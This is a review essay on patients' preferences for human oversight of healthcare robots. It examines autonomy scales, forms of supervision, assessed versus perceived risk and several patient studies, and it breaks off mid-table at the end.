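# How Much Human Oversight Patients Want Over Healthcare Robots, and How Task Risk Changes It

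## Healthcare robots, levels of autonomy and the meaning of risk

Healthcare robots are movable machines that carry out part of a patient's care, or of the work around it, automatically or with some independence. They range from carts that bring clean linen to a ward to arms that mill bone during surgery. If a linen cart takes a corner badly, it blocks a corridor or bruises a shin, so an occasional check by a porter is probably enough oversight. A milling arm that follows the wrong path can cripple someone, which raises the question of who should watch it, from how close, and with what power to intervene.

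Human oversight, in the broad sense, covers any arrangement in which a person can watch, approve, correct or stop what a robot does. The person may steer every movement or read a log the next morning, and the robot may decide a great deal or nothing at all. Patients and engineers may also disagree about which tasks are dangerous. The common claim that patients accept robots for low-risk care but want a human in charge once the task seems dangerous is therefore hard to test as it stands.

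### The main kinds of robot

*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) sorts the robots by whom they help and how. Surgical robots support surgeons during operations. With the best known, Intuitive's da Vinci, a surgeon at a console moves instruments inside the patient's body. Physically assistive robots help through contact, such as a robotic arm that lifts food to the mouth of someone who cannot hold a spoon. This group includes rehabilitation robots, which support a limb or the whole body during exercise, for instance while a patient relearns to walk. Socially assistive robots help by talking, coaching or demonstrating, usually without physical force. A familiar example is Paro, a robotic seal that people with dementia stroke and talk to.

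Hospital service robots carry supplies, dispense medicines and disinfect rooms, so they serve the staff and the building more than any one patient. Examination robots fit the scheme least well because they touch patients without treating them, as when a robotic arm slides an ultrasound probe over a patient's belly.

As of late 2026, robots in clinical use have bounded, supervised autonomy, according to *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The robot performs a defined task, and clinicians remain responsible for interpretation, consent and the final decision. Most systems rely on fixed behaviours, operate only in particular settings or need a clinician's close control. Robots in laboratories have shown more autonomy than those in hospitals. One removed a gallbladder by itself, though on tissue outside a living body (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy,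 but surgeons still run the operating room*).

### Two scales of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task it does without a person. *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) presents a ten-level scale for service robots, based on how a person and a robot divide the work of sensing the surroundings, planning and acting in each task. The scale runs from a person doing everything by hand to a robot doing everything alone.

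A robot that brings a glass of water to someone in bed could work at several levels of autonomy. Near the bottom of the scale, a person steers it by joystick, looking through its camera. A few levels up, the robot and the person both propose routes, the person picks one, and the robot drives it. Further up, the robot senses, plans and drives while the person watches and may step in, or it calls for help when it gets stuck. Near the top, the person supplies only the goal ("bring water"), or only monitors and overrides. Many robots in care are semi-autonomous, meaning that they carry out some steps or decisions themselves while a person controls others. Beer and colleagues advise designers to consider how critical the task is, and who would be accountable for a failure, before picking a level.

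In studies that label robots by level of autonomy, *full autonomy* can mean less than a reader expects. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review from 2025, classes a robot as fully autonomous if it performs each action itself, even when a person has told it to fetch food or clean the room. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* criticises scales that measure only how much a human is involved. Such a scale cannot show whether people who hesitate to deal with a robot dislike losing control or find an intelligent machine threatening. A stop button might reassure a patient who dislikes losing control but do little for one who finds the machine threatening.

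Yang and colleagues proposed an autonomy scale for surgery in *Medical Robotics* (2017). It runs from level 0, no autonomy, to level 5, full autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues applied an adapted version without level 0 to the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 robots.

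| Level | What the robot does | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing by itself | Level not used |
| 1, robot assistance | Helps while the surgeon keeps continuous control | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a preprogrammed action within an operation | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews before the robot acts | 3 (6%) |
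| 4, high autonomy | Makes decisions during a procedure under a surgeon's supervision | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation with no human involved | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone for knee and hip surgery, take prostate biopsies, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. One of the four at level 2 removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, following a planned map. Manufacturers had supplied clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, but those 19 included all three at level 3.

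This count is getting old, but it is still the newest by level, and *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, relies on it. The total has since grown to more than 50 FDA-authorised robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a December 2026 report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. It is unclear how the newer systems divide among the levels. Regulators expect more autonomy. In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on surgical robots (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It also invited patients, as well as manufacturers and clinicians, to its December workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices (FDA, 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*).

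Experts also disagree about which level a given machine belongs to. Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put it at level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, removes the bone. They also put laser eye surgery at level 4, because once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye, the laser cuts the flap and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that the machines it clears have no autonomy.

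Much of this dispute is about whether a machine that follows a fixed program counts as autonomous, or only one that makes choices. The count by Lee and colleagues is the safer guide to robots that plan for the individual patient, but Gumbs and colleagues are right that patients have long let machines cut them without a person guiding the tool. A survey question about "an autonomous surgical robot" could refer to either kind of machine, and respondents who picture a laser may answer quite differently from those who picture a robot surgeon.

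### Forms of oversight

A robot's level of autonomy only partly determines how closely someone must watch it. A surgeon could supervise the same milling robot with a hand on the stop button or from an office down the hall.

Direct control is the closest form of oversight, in which a person makes every movement and the robot transmits it. Teleoperation is direct control from a distance, whether across the room or much further. *Robotic Ultrasound Imaging* (Jiang, Salcudean and Navab, 2023) describes a teleoperated ultrasound robot that examined 100 patients from 1,125 kilometres away. *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026) reports that companies are now preparing for surgeons to operate from hundreds of miles away. Jiang and colleagues judge teleoperated ultrasound easier to certify than autonomous ultrasound, since an expert makes every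 decision. Patients might see it differently, because a remote surgeon has full control of the instruments but is not in the building.

Under shared control, the person and the robot both control the same task. In one ultrasound system that Jiang and colleagues review, a program controlled three of the probe's six directions of movement to keep the carotid artery in the centre of the image, and an expert controlled the other three. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* explains that with some dental implant robots, the dentist holds the drill while the robot's arm steadies it and confines its path.

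Approval is a looser form of oversight, in which the robot proposes an action, a person accepts or changes it, and the robot carries it out. The biopsy robot in the count by Lee and colleagues proposes where to put the needle, and the urologist can alter the plan. The degree of oversight depends heavily on how much each approval covers. A surgeon who approves every needle placement can react between placements, whereas one who approves a milling plan has approved every cut that follows.

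Another form of oversight is to have a person present with a stop button. While a milling robot works, the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool, ready to halt it. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides by an FDA official, lists several ways this can fail. The machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt. A user with little to do may lose track of the patient's condition. Overseers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

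Remote monitoring lets one person look after several machines. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* contrasts teleoperated robots, which need an operator throughout the task, with delivery robots, which can take orders at intervals and work unwatched in between. Agler sees a similar benefit in self-adjusting ventilators, which could let caregivers manage more patients during a pandemic.

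The loosest form of oversight is for a person to review the robot's actions afterwards. The established medical example is the pacemaker, though it is hardly a robot in the everyday sense. Gumbs and colleagues point out that it senses the heartbeat and acts on it for years with no clinician in the loop. A clinic reads its stored data at check-ups.

These forms combine in practice, and a single machine can move between them within one procedure. *The robotic PIANO*, an October 2026 review of human factors in robotic surgery, therefore recommends that every automated function have stated override rights, a plan for handing control back and an accountable supervisor. The phrase "a human in charge" is too vague for a question in preference research, because a respondent who says yes may want a surgeon's hands on the controls or only someone available if needed.

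### Assessed risk and perceived risk

Engineers and regulators estimate the danger of a task from the severity and probability of harm. This is assessed risk, and ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines it as the combination of those two quantities. The probability itself has two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Suppose a linen cart fails to detect a person once in 10,000 trips, and one in 50 of those failures causes an injury. The probability of injury is then 1 in 500,000 per trip. A person with a stop button mainly reduces P2, because the sensor still fails but the person can stop the cart in time. If the harm follows within a fraction of a second, as it might with a blade, the overseer can hardly reduce P2 and adds little safety, even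 if the patient finds their presence comforting.

Regulators decide how strictly to treat a device by assessing its risk. The FDA classes devices as low, moderate or high risk, and it has so far classed all surgical robots as moderate. That follows a precedent from 1993, when it cleared a robot for positioning an endoscope. Agler notes that adding autonomy may push a device into a stricter class, but autonomy and risk are separate. Lee and colleagues make the same point about their own autonomy scale, since the danger depends on the procedure. A hair-transplant robot is at level 3 and a da Vinci robot used in cancer surgery is at level 1, but few people would consider the hair transplant more dangerous.

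The FDA has begun to consider autonomy and risk separately, at least for software. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper that rates these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Functions that patients use directly may need tighter controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to spot an error.

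Perceived risk is how dangerous the task seems to the patient, which can differ from expert estimates. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how several groups ranked the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them twenty-second. The experts' judgments tracked estimates of yearly deaths. Lay judgments depended more on other qualities of the hazard, which Slovic mostly traced to two factors. Dread includes a feeling of having no control and the prospect of fatal consequences. Unfamiliarity means that the hazard is new, hard to observe or poorly understood. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted it regulated.

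Slovic's 30 items included surgery and X-rays but no robots, and people ranked them as general categories, not as procedures they were about to undergo. Applying his findings to a patient facing a healthcare robot is therefore an inference, though a plausible one. Surgery by a robot is unfamiliar to most people, an anaesthetised patient has no control, and a wrong cut may be irreversible, which is close to what Slovic's respondents feared in fatal hazards.

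Assessed risk and perceived risk probably diverge when a robot draws blood. An engineer assessing the robot would list bruises, a second needle stick and, rarely, an injured nerve. The patient has to hold still while a machine inserts a needle. Someone afraid of needles could easily find this more alarming than a robot that sorts their tablets, although the wrong tablet can kill. A hospital that assigned its nurses by assessed risk would have one check the tablets, while a hospital that went by perceived risk would have her supervise the blood draw.

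### What each type of evidence can show

In most research on these preferences, people answer questions about robots they have never encountered. In a vignette survey, participants read a short scenario and judge it. If researchers randomly vary one detail, such as whether the robot takes a temperature or makes an incision, they can show whether that detail changes the answers. These surveys measure stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose, and a two-sentence description leaves participants to imagine much of the situation.

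Choice experiments also use hypothetical cases, but they make participants give up one benefit to get another. A participant might choose between an operation with the surgeon in the room after a three-month wait and the same operation under remote supervision next week. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how many extra weeks people would wait to have the surgeon in the room, which they cannot learn from approval ratings. Interviews are better for learning the reasons behind preferences. A patient can explain that she wants the nurse there for conversation rather than safety, a reason that a questionnaire might not list. But twenty interviews are too few to establish how common that reason is.

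Field trials put people in front of a real robot and record whether they let it continue, call for help or press stop. These trials cover a limited range of tasks, because no ethics committee would let researchers leave a patient alone with an unproven surgical robot. They tend to test gentler work and usually keep staff within reach. Evidence about dangerous tasks therefore comes largely from people imagining a robot, so comparisons between this evidence and trial results involve differences in both risk and realism. The participants often differ too. Many surveys draw on the general public or hospital staff, and a healthy person may want a quite different level of oversight from a patient who is having surgery that day.

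## The case for more oversight as risk rises

A common view is that people should watch a healthcare robot more closely as its task becomes more dangerous. A robot that coaches arm exercises would need only occasional checks by a therapist, while a robot that cuts bone would need a surgeon beside it throughout. The case is partly practical, since hospitals have too few staff to watch every robot and some mistakes do far more harm than others. It also rests on the claim that patients want closer oversight of riskier tasks.

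Most of the argument for more oversight as risk rises appears in a two-page paper on stroke rehabilitation. Johnson, Mohan and Mendonca (2018), in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*, studied how occupational therapists work with stroke patients to design a robot that could do some of the same work. They ended by proposing who should be able to stop the robot.

### What the stroke therapists did

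The researchers analysed eight videos in which a therapist helped a stroke patient practise an everyday task. *A Stimulus-Response Model Of Therapist-Patient Interactions In Task-Oriented Stroke Therapy*, a 2017 version of the study by the same three people, lists the tasks, which included arranging flowers, making iced tea, sweeping a pavement and shaving. Two therapists independently coded each video, noting the on-screen therapist's role and the words or movements that led it to change. Their codings agreed closely.

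| Therapist's role | What the patient does | Times the role occurred | Share of the therapist's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Watches the therapist do the task | 6 | 7% |
| Observer | Does the task alone | 33 | 41% |
| Helper | Does the task with the therapist's assistance | 34 | 52% |

The demonstrator role may be rare only because the recordings began after the therapist had explained the task. An observing therapist could become a helper when the patient failed to lift an arm or asked for assistance, and therapists spent longer helping patients who could do little for themselves. They moved closer when they saw trouble, and did not simply follow a prior estimate of the task's danger. The results pool all eight tasks, so they do not show whether therapists stayed nearer for shaving than for flowers. These therapists were also overseeing a patient, which differs somewhat from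 overseeing a robot.

Johnson, Mohan and Mendonca then considered a humanoid robot in the therapist's place. Coaching robots can already demonstrate and observe, but helping is harder because the robot has to take hold of a weak arm and let go again. Few robots switch between contact and no contact, since a collision could hurt someone. Helping is the riskiest role and also took up most of the therapists' time, which makes it harder for robots to free that time.

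They propose that the clinician and the patient should both be able to change or stop what the robot is doing at any time if an encounter seems too risky. They call this shared control, although nobody has to steer the robot's arm together with the robot. The power to intervene would exist during every exercise, from the gentlest to the most forceful, and only its use would depend on risk.

### A claim without a source

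The researchers support the proposal with an earlier finding that "patients preferred humans to oversee tasks that they perceived as being high-risk" and were comfortable with a robot doing low-risk ones. People now make this claim about patients and robots in general, in almost the same words. But the researchers cite no source for it. Their seven references cover subjects such as labour shortages, therapy robots and a statistic for measuring agreement, and none of the titles suggests a survey of patients' preferences. The 2017 version of the study does not contain the quoted sentence.

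The best lead is the same group's earlier work on a robot that combined a video screen on wheels with the upper half of a small humanoid. In *Usability feedback of patients and therapists on a conceptual mobile service robot*, Wilk and Johnson (2014) demonstrated the robot to patients and clinicians and surveyed their reactions. The abstract describes how a therapist could talk to a patient through the robot and supervise exercises, but does not mention risk. The registry entry for a University of Pennsylvania study, *Mobile Service Robot for Task-Oriented Stroke Therapy*, lists two questionnaires, only one of which is labeled as being for patients. It records 62 participants between 2014 and 2016.

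*Design of an Affordable Socially Assistive Robot for Remote Health* (Johnson, Sobrepera and colleagues, 2019) later reported clinicians' reactions to this robot. The team surveyed 42 clinicians at rehabilitation hospitals and 20 at a day centre. They also collected patients' views but left them out of the paper. The 62 clinicians alone match the number in the registry, so it is unclear how many patients answered. The omitted patient survey could be the "previous study", but that is a guess, and the 2018 sentence can't be relied on as evidence of what patients want until someone confirms its source.

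The milder half of the sentence has some independent support. In *A Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Patients*, most of the participating patients and family carers were interested in trying a coaching robot, both in the clinic and at home. The main drawback they named was that the robot lacked human abilities, such as holding a conversation or guiding a limb. Patients also thought such a robot could help professional carers manage their workload.

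### Scarce staff and unequal errors

Therapists' limited time is a reason for graded oversight regardless of what patients prefer. While a therapist is watching a robot, they can't treat another patient. At the day centre in Philadelphia where Johnson, Sobrepera and colleagues showed their robot, eight rehabilitation clinicians served 500 older adults, about 30% of whom had had a stroke. If each clinician spent a full 40-hour week seeing these people, each person would get about 38 minutes a week. A robot that needed a therapist beside it for every exercise would not increase that time.

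Therapy robots have often needed even more attention than that. The organisers of the 2018 workshop noted that a human operator typically controlled the robot without the patient's knowledge, and that this was not a sustainable way to deliver care. They wanted robots with some autonomy under a therapist's supervision. In the same proceedings, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek explained why stroke therapy particularly needs such robots. Recovering the use of an arm takes more repetitions than fit into a therapy session, and patients have to continue alone after the programme ends. But the researchers also asked whether it is medically responsible to leave a stroke patient with an autonomous robot and no human supervisor, since the robot might malfunction.

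The graded view answers that it depends on what the robot could do to the patient. Extending the earlier formula for the probability of harm, P1 × P2, makes the argument more exact. Let S be the severity of the harm, r the fraction of it that an overseer can prevent, and t the hours of the overseer's time that the task takes. Then

harm prevented per hour of oversight = (P1 × P2 × S × r) / t

To prevent as much harm as possible with a fixed number of staff hours, a hospital should assign overseers first to the tasks where each hour of oversight prevents the most harm.

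An example with invented numbers shows how much more oversight can help when a task is riskier. Suppose a coaching robot gives a bad instruction that strains a patient's shoulder in one session out of 5,000, and the patient loses ten days of good health. The expected loss is 0.002 days per session. Suppose a second robot moves the patient's arm itself and causes an injury in one session out of 2,000, and the patient loses 200 days. The expected loss is then 0.1 days per session, or 50 times as much. If a therapist in the room would prevent half of the harm in either case, supervising a session with the second robot would prevent 50 times as much harm as supervising one with the first.

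Under the formula, higher risk does not always justify more oversight. When harm comes too fast for an overseer to react, r is close to zero, and the hospital might do more good by spending the money on a slower or better-tested machine. Oversight of low-risk tasks can also be worthwhile if it takes little staff time. If one therapist can monitor twenty coaching robots by video and still prevent half of the harm, t falls to a twentieth of its original value, and the gap between the two robots shrinks from 50-fold to 2.5-fold. The argument therefore favours looser forms of oversight for low-risk tasks, but it does not show that they need none.

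One project from the 2018 workshop shows loose oversight in practice. Becerra and Matarić described a small robot called Kiwi that spent 37 days in the home of a seven-year-old boy with autism. The family switched it on themselves, and over 20 sessions it led him through number games, giving instructions and feedback without an operator. A parent filled in a short questionnaire after each session and spoke to the researchers once a week, and cameras recorded the play. The worst error one would normally expect from such a robot is a confusing hint about counting. Yet the boy was scared of Kiwi at first, according to his parent, who gradually got him used to it. Even a task with little assessed risk needed an adult nearby at the start, to help with the boy's fear rather than to prevent injury.

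### Fifty surgical patients at Vanderbilt

The argument about staff hours shows where a hospital would do best to place its overseers, but not that patients would agree. The most detailed recent evidence on patients' views comes from surgery. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had had an operation at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They held the interviews by video call between April and July 2025, and most lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

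The participants were real patients, which is unusual in this field, but they were a small fraction of the roughly 25,000 people eligible, all of whom had had surgery there in the previous three years. The team contacted 572 of them by email and, if necessary, by phone. After exclusions and refusals, 61 consented and 50 completed an interview. The article gives a participation rate of 9.7%, though 50 out of 572 is 8.7%. The researchers deliberately recruited more women and members of ethnic minorities, so 62% of the participants were women and 42% were Black. Of the participants, 46% had had robot-assisted surgery and 16% did not know whether they had.

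Nobody in the study had encountered the kind of robot they were asked about. The interviewer began each interview by describing today's surgical robots, which the surgeon controls, and then semi-autonomous ones still in development, including several of their benefits. When later asked why they would accept an operation by one of the new robots, participants mainly cited its benefits. Some participants may have been repeating what they had just heard, so overall willingness is probably higher than it would have been after a neutral description. It is less obvious why the introduction would have affected answers to some later questions more than others.

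Those questions asked about six parts of an operation that the robot might control:

- planning the surgery
- making surgical decisions
- moving the instruments
- taking the patient's preferences into account
- changing the plan, for instance by halting the procedure
- making decisions that could leave the patient disabled

Participants rated their willingness on a five-point scale. Wu and colleagues counted only the top two answers, "quite a bit" and "extremely", as high willingness, so "somewhat willing" fell into the low group. By this fairly strict measure, 56% were highly willing to have semi-autonomous surgery overall. If the robot controlled the instruments, the figure was 43% in the results section and 46% in the abstract. Since 43% of 50 is not a whole number, a few participants may have skipped the question. If the robot controlled decisions that could cause disability, only 14%,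 about seven people, were highly willing.

With only 50 participants, the exact percentages are unreliable. Even if the participants had been a random sample of surgical patients, the true figure among all such patients could be anywhere from about 7% to 26% where the sample gave 14%, and from about 30% to 57% where it gave 43%. But these ranges do not overlap, and the same people answered both questions, so the difference between the two percentages is much more reliable than either percentage alone.

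The participants' own explanations also point towards risk. When asked about their overall willingness, they were more willing to accept the robot for an operation with a low risk of complications, such as removing an appendix, than for brain surgery. A 59-year-old woman thought that an appendix "should be pretty easy" for a robot, but was uneasy about a triple bypass. After a mistake in brain surgery, she said, "you're just screwed for life". Much as an engineer would, she considered how likely the robot was to fail, how bad the result would be, and whether it could be undone. Another woman, aged 53, worried about a glitch that would leave the surgeon too little time to correct it, which amounts to worrying that r is small.

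Some patients saw a longer, harder operation as a reason to give the robot more to do. A 64-year-old woman whose brain surgery lasted almost 16 hours, all of it done by one surgeon, would have liked a robot there to take some of the pressure off him. A man whose operation was fifth or sixth on the surgeon's list that day felt much the same about tiredness. Both saw the surgeon as one of the sources of danger. The usual claim that patients want more human oversight as risk rises doesn't fit these two, because it depends on patients seeing the robot as the risk and the human as the protection.

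Another problem with using the drop from 43% to 14% as a measure of risk is that the two questions differ partly in who makes a choice that the patient will have to live with. Moving instruments is a physical skill, and a robot that does it badly can disable a patient just as a bad decision can. Someone might trust a machine to hold a scalpel steadily in a very dangerous place and still want a person to decide whether to sacrifice a nerve to remove a tumour. The comparison between an appendix and a brain is a cleaner test of risk, but that contrast came from open-ended answers, and the researchers do not report how many people drew it.

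### Three degrees of surgical autonomy

*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger survey, which asked 1,221 adults from the US general public about surgical robots. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and each received 25 cents. They answered in October 2020, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The respondents were fairly young and healthy, with an average age of 38 and about two-thirds rating their own health as very good or excellent. Three-quarters had a college degree.

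Respondents read definitions of three kinds of surgical robot. A surgical extender, such as the da Vinci, moves only as the surgeon directs. A semi-autonomous robot uses the patient's data to guide the surgeon but takes no action without the surgeon's input. An autonomous robot performs tasks without direct interaction with the surgeon. Respondents viewed the first two more favourably than the third (P < .001). The researchers compared scores on a seven-point scale, so the survey does not show what percentage of people would consent to each kind of operation.

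The survey and the Vanderbilt interviews use "semi-autonomous" differently. In the survey, it describes a machine that advises, while in the interviews it described one that could carry out some actions without the surgeon's control. The survey found that people prefer robots that leave every action to a surgeon over robots that do not, which is a narrower finding than public acceptance of semi-autonomous surgery in the usual sense.

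Shen and colleagues also tried to explain these attitudes. They used a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates how strongly several beliefs, each measured by two or three questions, predict an overall opinion. The result can be written as

attitude = 0.71 × time risk + 0.61 × personal risk + 0.53 × reliability − 0.33 × usefulness − 0.01 × social risk

Personal risk here means physical safety, time risk means delay and inconvenience, and social risk means disapproval from friends and family. Higher scores mean more favourable answers, so a high personal risk score means the person thinks the technology is safe. A personal risk score one standard deviation higher was associated with an attitude about 0.61 standard deviations more favourable, if other beliefs were the same. The effects of usefulness and social risk were not statistically significant. Together, the beliefs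 explained 62% of the variation in attitudes.

This is weaker evidence that danger matters to people than it first appears. Time risk has the largest weight, but the abstract concludes that it has no significant impact, and the article never reconciles the two. The measures of safety and reliability are also poor. Questions that measure the same belief should produce similar answers, and researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, for which Shen and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as low. Time risk reached 0.75, but personal risk reached only 0.22 and reliability 0.26. With two or three questions per belief, an alpha of 0.22 implies an average correlation of only about 0.1 between answers, so a person who gave a reassuring answer to one question about safety was hardly more likely to give one to the next. The weights of 0.61 and 0.53 may therefore reflect something other than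 safety and reliability, and it would be unwise to quote them as the importance of risk to patients.

Another limit of the design matters more for the graded view: the survey varied how much the robot did by itself but did not specify the operation. It can therefore show that people who consider surgical robots dangerous like them less, but not that the same person would want closer oversight for a bypass than for an appendix removal.

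Respondents in worse health were less favourable to autonomous surgery (P = .003), though not to the other two kinds. Since sick people are more likely to need an operation, a survey of healthy adults may well underestimate how much human control surgical patients want. However, people who had previously had surgery did not differ from those who had not. Some respondents may also have misunderstood today's robots. In a 2016 survey that Shen and colleagues cite, 21% of the public believed that surgeon-controlled robots already acted autonomously.

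An earlier neurosurgery study did compare tasks. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, Palmisciano and colleagues (2020) found that patients were more favourable to autonomous technology in non-invasive uses, such as planning an operation or imaging beforehand, than in the surgery itself, as the graded view predicts. But the patients may have been responding to how easily an error could be caught as much as to the harm it could do. A bad plan for a brain operation could do as much damage as a slip of the instrument, but a surgeon can check a plan before anyone acts on it and has much less time to check a cut.

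### A gradient or a constant demand

The evidence so far mostly concerns how willing people are to let a robot act, whereas the graded view is about how much human oversight they want. The Vanderbilt interviews covered both, and the answers about oversight were not simply the reverse of the answers about willingness.

In a separate set of questions, participants rated how much control they wanted the surgeon, and then the robot, to have over each of the six parts of an operation. The scale ran from no control through equal control to total control. Nearly all participants wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control, meaning more than equal, over all six parts. Every participant also expected the surgeon to be in the room, even while the robot was doing the surgical work. In these answers, participants wanted about as much human control over moving the instruments as over making a decision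 that could disable someone.

In one respect, this demand is constant. If patients already want the surgeon highly involved in the least worrying part of an operation, higher risk can increase that demand only slightly. The result is evidence against removing the surgeon from supposedly routine steps on the grounds that patients care only about the dangerous ones.

Risk may still make a difference that these results don't show. Wu and colleagues combined every answer above equal control into a single category. A patient who wanted the surgeon to have slightly more than half of the control over the instruments, but total control over disabling decisions, would be in the same group both times, so the category could hide a preference for more oversight as risk rises. All six questions were also about surgery, where the patient is usually unconscious and being cut into. Every part of an operation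 may be high-risk compared with number games or exercise coaching. To find out whether risk changes how much oversight patients want, researchers would have to ask the same patients about tasks across that whole range.

Of the 50 participants, 38% wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments, and nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over them too. Around a third must therefore have wanted the robot and the surgeon each to have more than equal control. That would make no sense as a division of labour, but it does if they meant that the robot would make the movements while the surgeon remained in command of them. One participant, a 40-year-old woman, accepted a semi-autonomous robot provided that a human made the final decision.

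On this reading, patients want a surgeon who follows the operation and can take over, and this demand seems to be the same at every level of risk, at least within surgery. They also want a limit on how much the robot may do by itself, and that limit becomes stricter as the consequences become more serious. A surgeon might let the robot complete several steps in a row when operating on an appendix, but approve each step when operating on a brain tumour. The proposal by Johnson, Mohan and Mendonca is similar, since their clinician can always stop the robot but is expected to do so only when something seems dangerous.

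The graded view holds up in a weaker form. Risk is a reasonable guide to how much a robot should do between one human decision and the next, but the Vanderbilt answers give much less support to using it to decide whether a surgeon is needed at all. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that engineers could win acceptance by first developing the kinds of robot control that patients mind least, starting with control of instruments before control of decisions.

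If patients want a surgeon in the room whatever the robot is doing, a more capable robot frees few surgeons' hours, and any savings in staff time have to come from lower-risk work elsewhere. This weakens the argument based on staff shortages, at least in surgery. Some of the Vanderbilt patients wanted both wider access to surgery through robots and a person involved in the operation. The 53-year-old woman who feared a glitch had travelled four hours for her treatment, and she hoped that robots would one day bring excellent surgery to small hospitals like the one near her home. She also said that she would be less comfortable if a robot did the whole operation than if a person was connected to it. A surgeon operating remotely might meet both her wishes, but the participants all wanted the surgeon in the room.

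## The case for a human presence whatever the risk

On the graded view, a nurse could let a robot take temperatures alone and check the readings later, since a thermometer can do very little harm. Many nurses and some patients think a person should be there anyway. A nurse who takes a temperature also asks how the patient slept, notices that he hasn't touched his lunch, and is accountable if nobody treats the fever. The patient would lose all this even if the robot got every reading right.

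Reassurance, noticing and answerability are worth something even if the robot never fails, so making robots more reliable does not refute this view. The earlier formula for harm prevented per hour of oversight misses some of this value because it covers only harm that the robot might cause. For example, a nurse who spots a pressure sore while the robot takes the patient's temperature prevents harm that has nothing to do with the robot. Someone could therefore accept every number in that calculation and still think that the hospital had assigned its nurses to the wrong patients.

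### Thirteen patients in isolation

The fullest account from patients themselves comes from Catalonia. For *Robots in Healthcare*, Vallès-Peris, Barat-Auleda and Domènech (2021) interviewed 13 people aged 58 to 83 who had been in hospital with COVID-19 during the first two waves of 2020. The online interviews each lasted about an hour and a half. Towards the end, the interviewer asked whether a robot could do each of several hospital tasks and whether that would be desirable. The tasks included bringing food and medicines, cleaning the room, measuring vital signs, helping the patient out of bed and giving test results.

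The researchers found no task that the patients agreed on handing to a robot. The same person could welcome robots at one point in the conversation and reject them at another. Even the safest tasks were not obvious ones to hand over. A 72-year-old man so enjoyed the nurses' two- or three-minute visits to take his vital signs that he shaved and dressed for them. Taking vital signs is among the least risky hospital tasks, and a robot could have done it just as safely, but he would have lost some of the little company he had. A woman of the same age said it helped if the person giving her an injection simply asked how she was. Patients valued these visits even though the staff wore so much protective equipment that patients often could not tell one nurse from another.

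A 63-year-old woman said she would have been indifferent to a robot taking her readings because she felt fine, but she thought someone who was really ill needed the nurse's smile or a hand to hold. The graded view leaves out this distinction, because the task and the danger from the robot are the same in both cases. If she is right, a hospital should decide who gets human company by how ill or frightened the patient is, rather than by how risky the robot's task is.

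Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute the contradictory answers to two ways of talking about care. When the patients talked about their own treatment, they equated good care with care from people and saw robots as a threat to it. When they talked about the overcrowded hospital, they saw robots as a way to protect exhausted staff from infection and overwork, even if they had to give up some human contact. The researchers therefore doubt that describing the tasks more precisely would settle the disagreement, which would make it harder to list the jobs that patients will happily leave to machines.

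Thirteen interviews can't rule out a pattern that a larger study would find, though, and none of these patients had ever dealt with a robot. The hospitals had also banned visitors, which must have made time with a nurse matter more than usual. Patients with regular visitors may care less about who takes their temperature. But everyone in the study had a supportive family to phone, so people with nobody to call might miss the nurse even more.

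### Who speaks for the patient

Two other studies support the case for a human presence, but nurses supplied most of the evidence in both. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) examined plans for a German robot arm that would help nurses hold and turn bedridden patients. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) asked intensive care nurses in Istanbul to discuss invented situations involving AI and robots.

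| Study | Who spoke | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Vallès-Peris and colleagues | 13 people who had been in hospital with COVID-19 | Imagined hospital robots |
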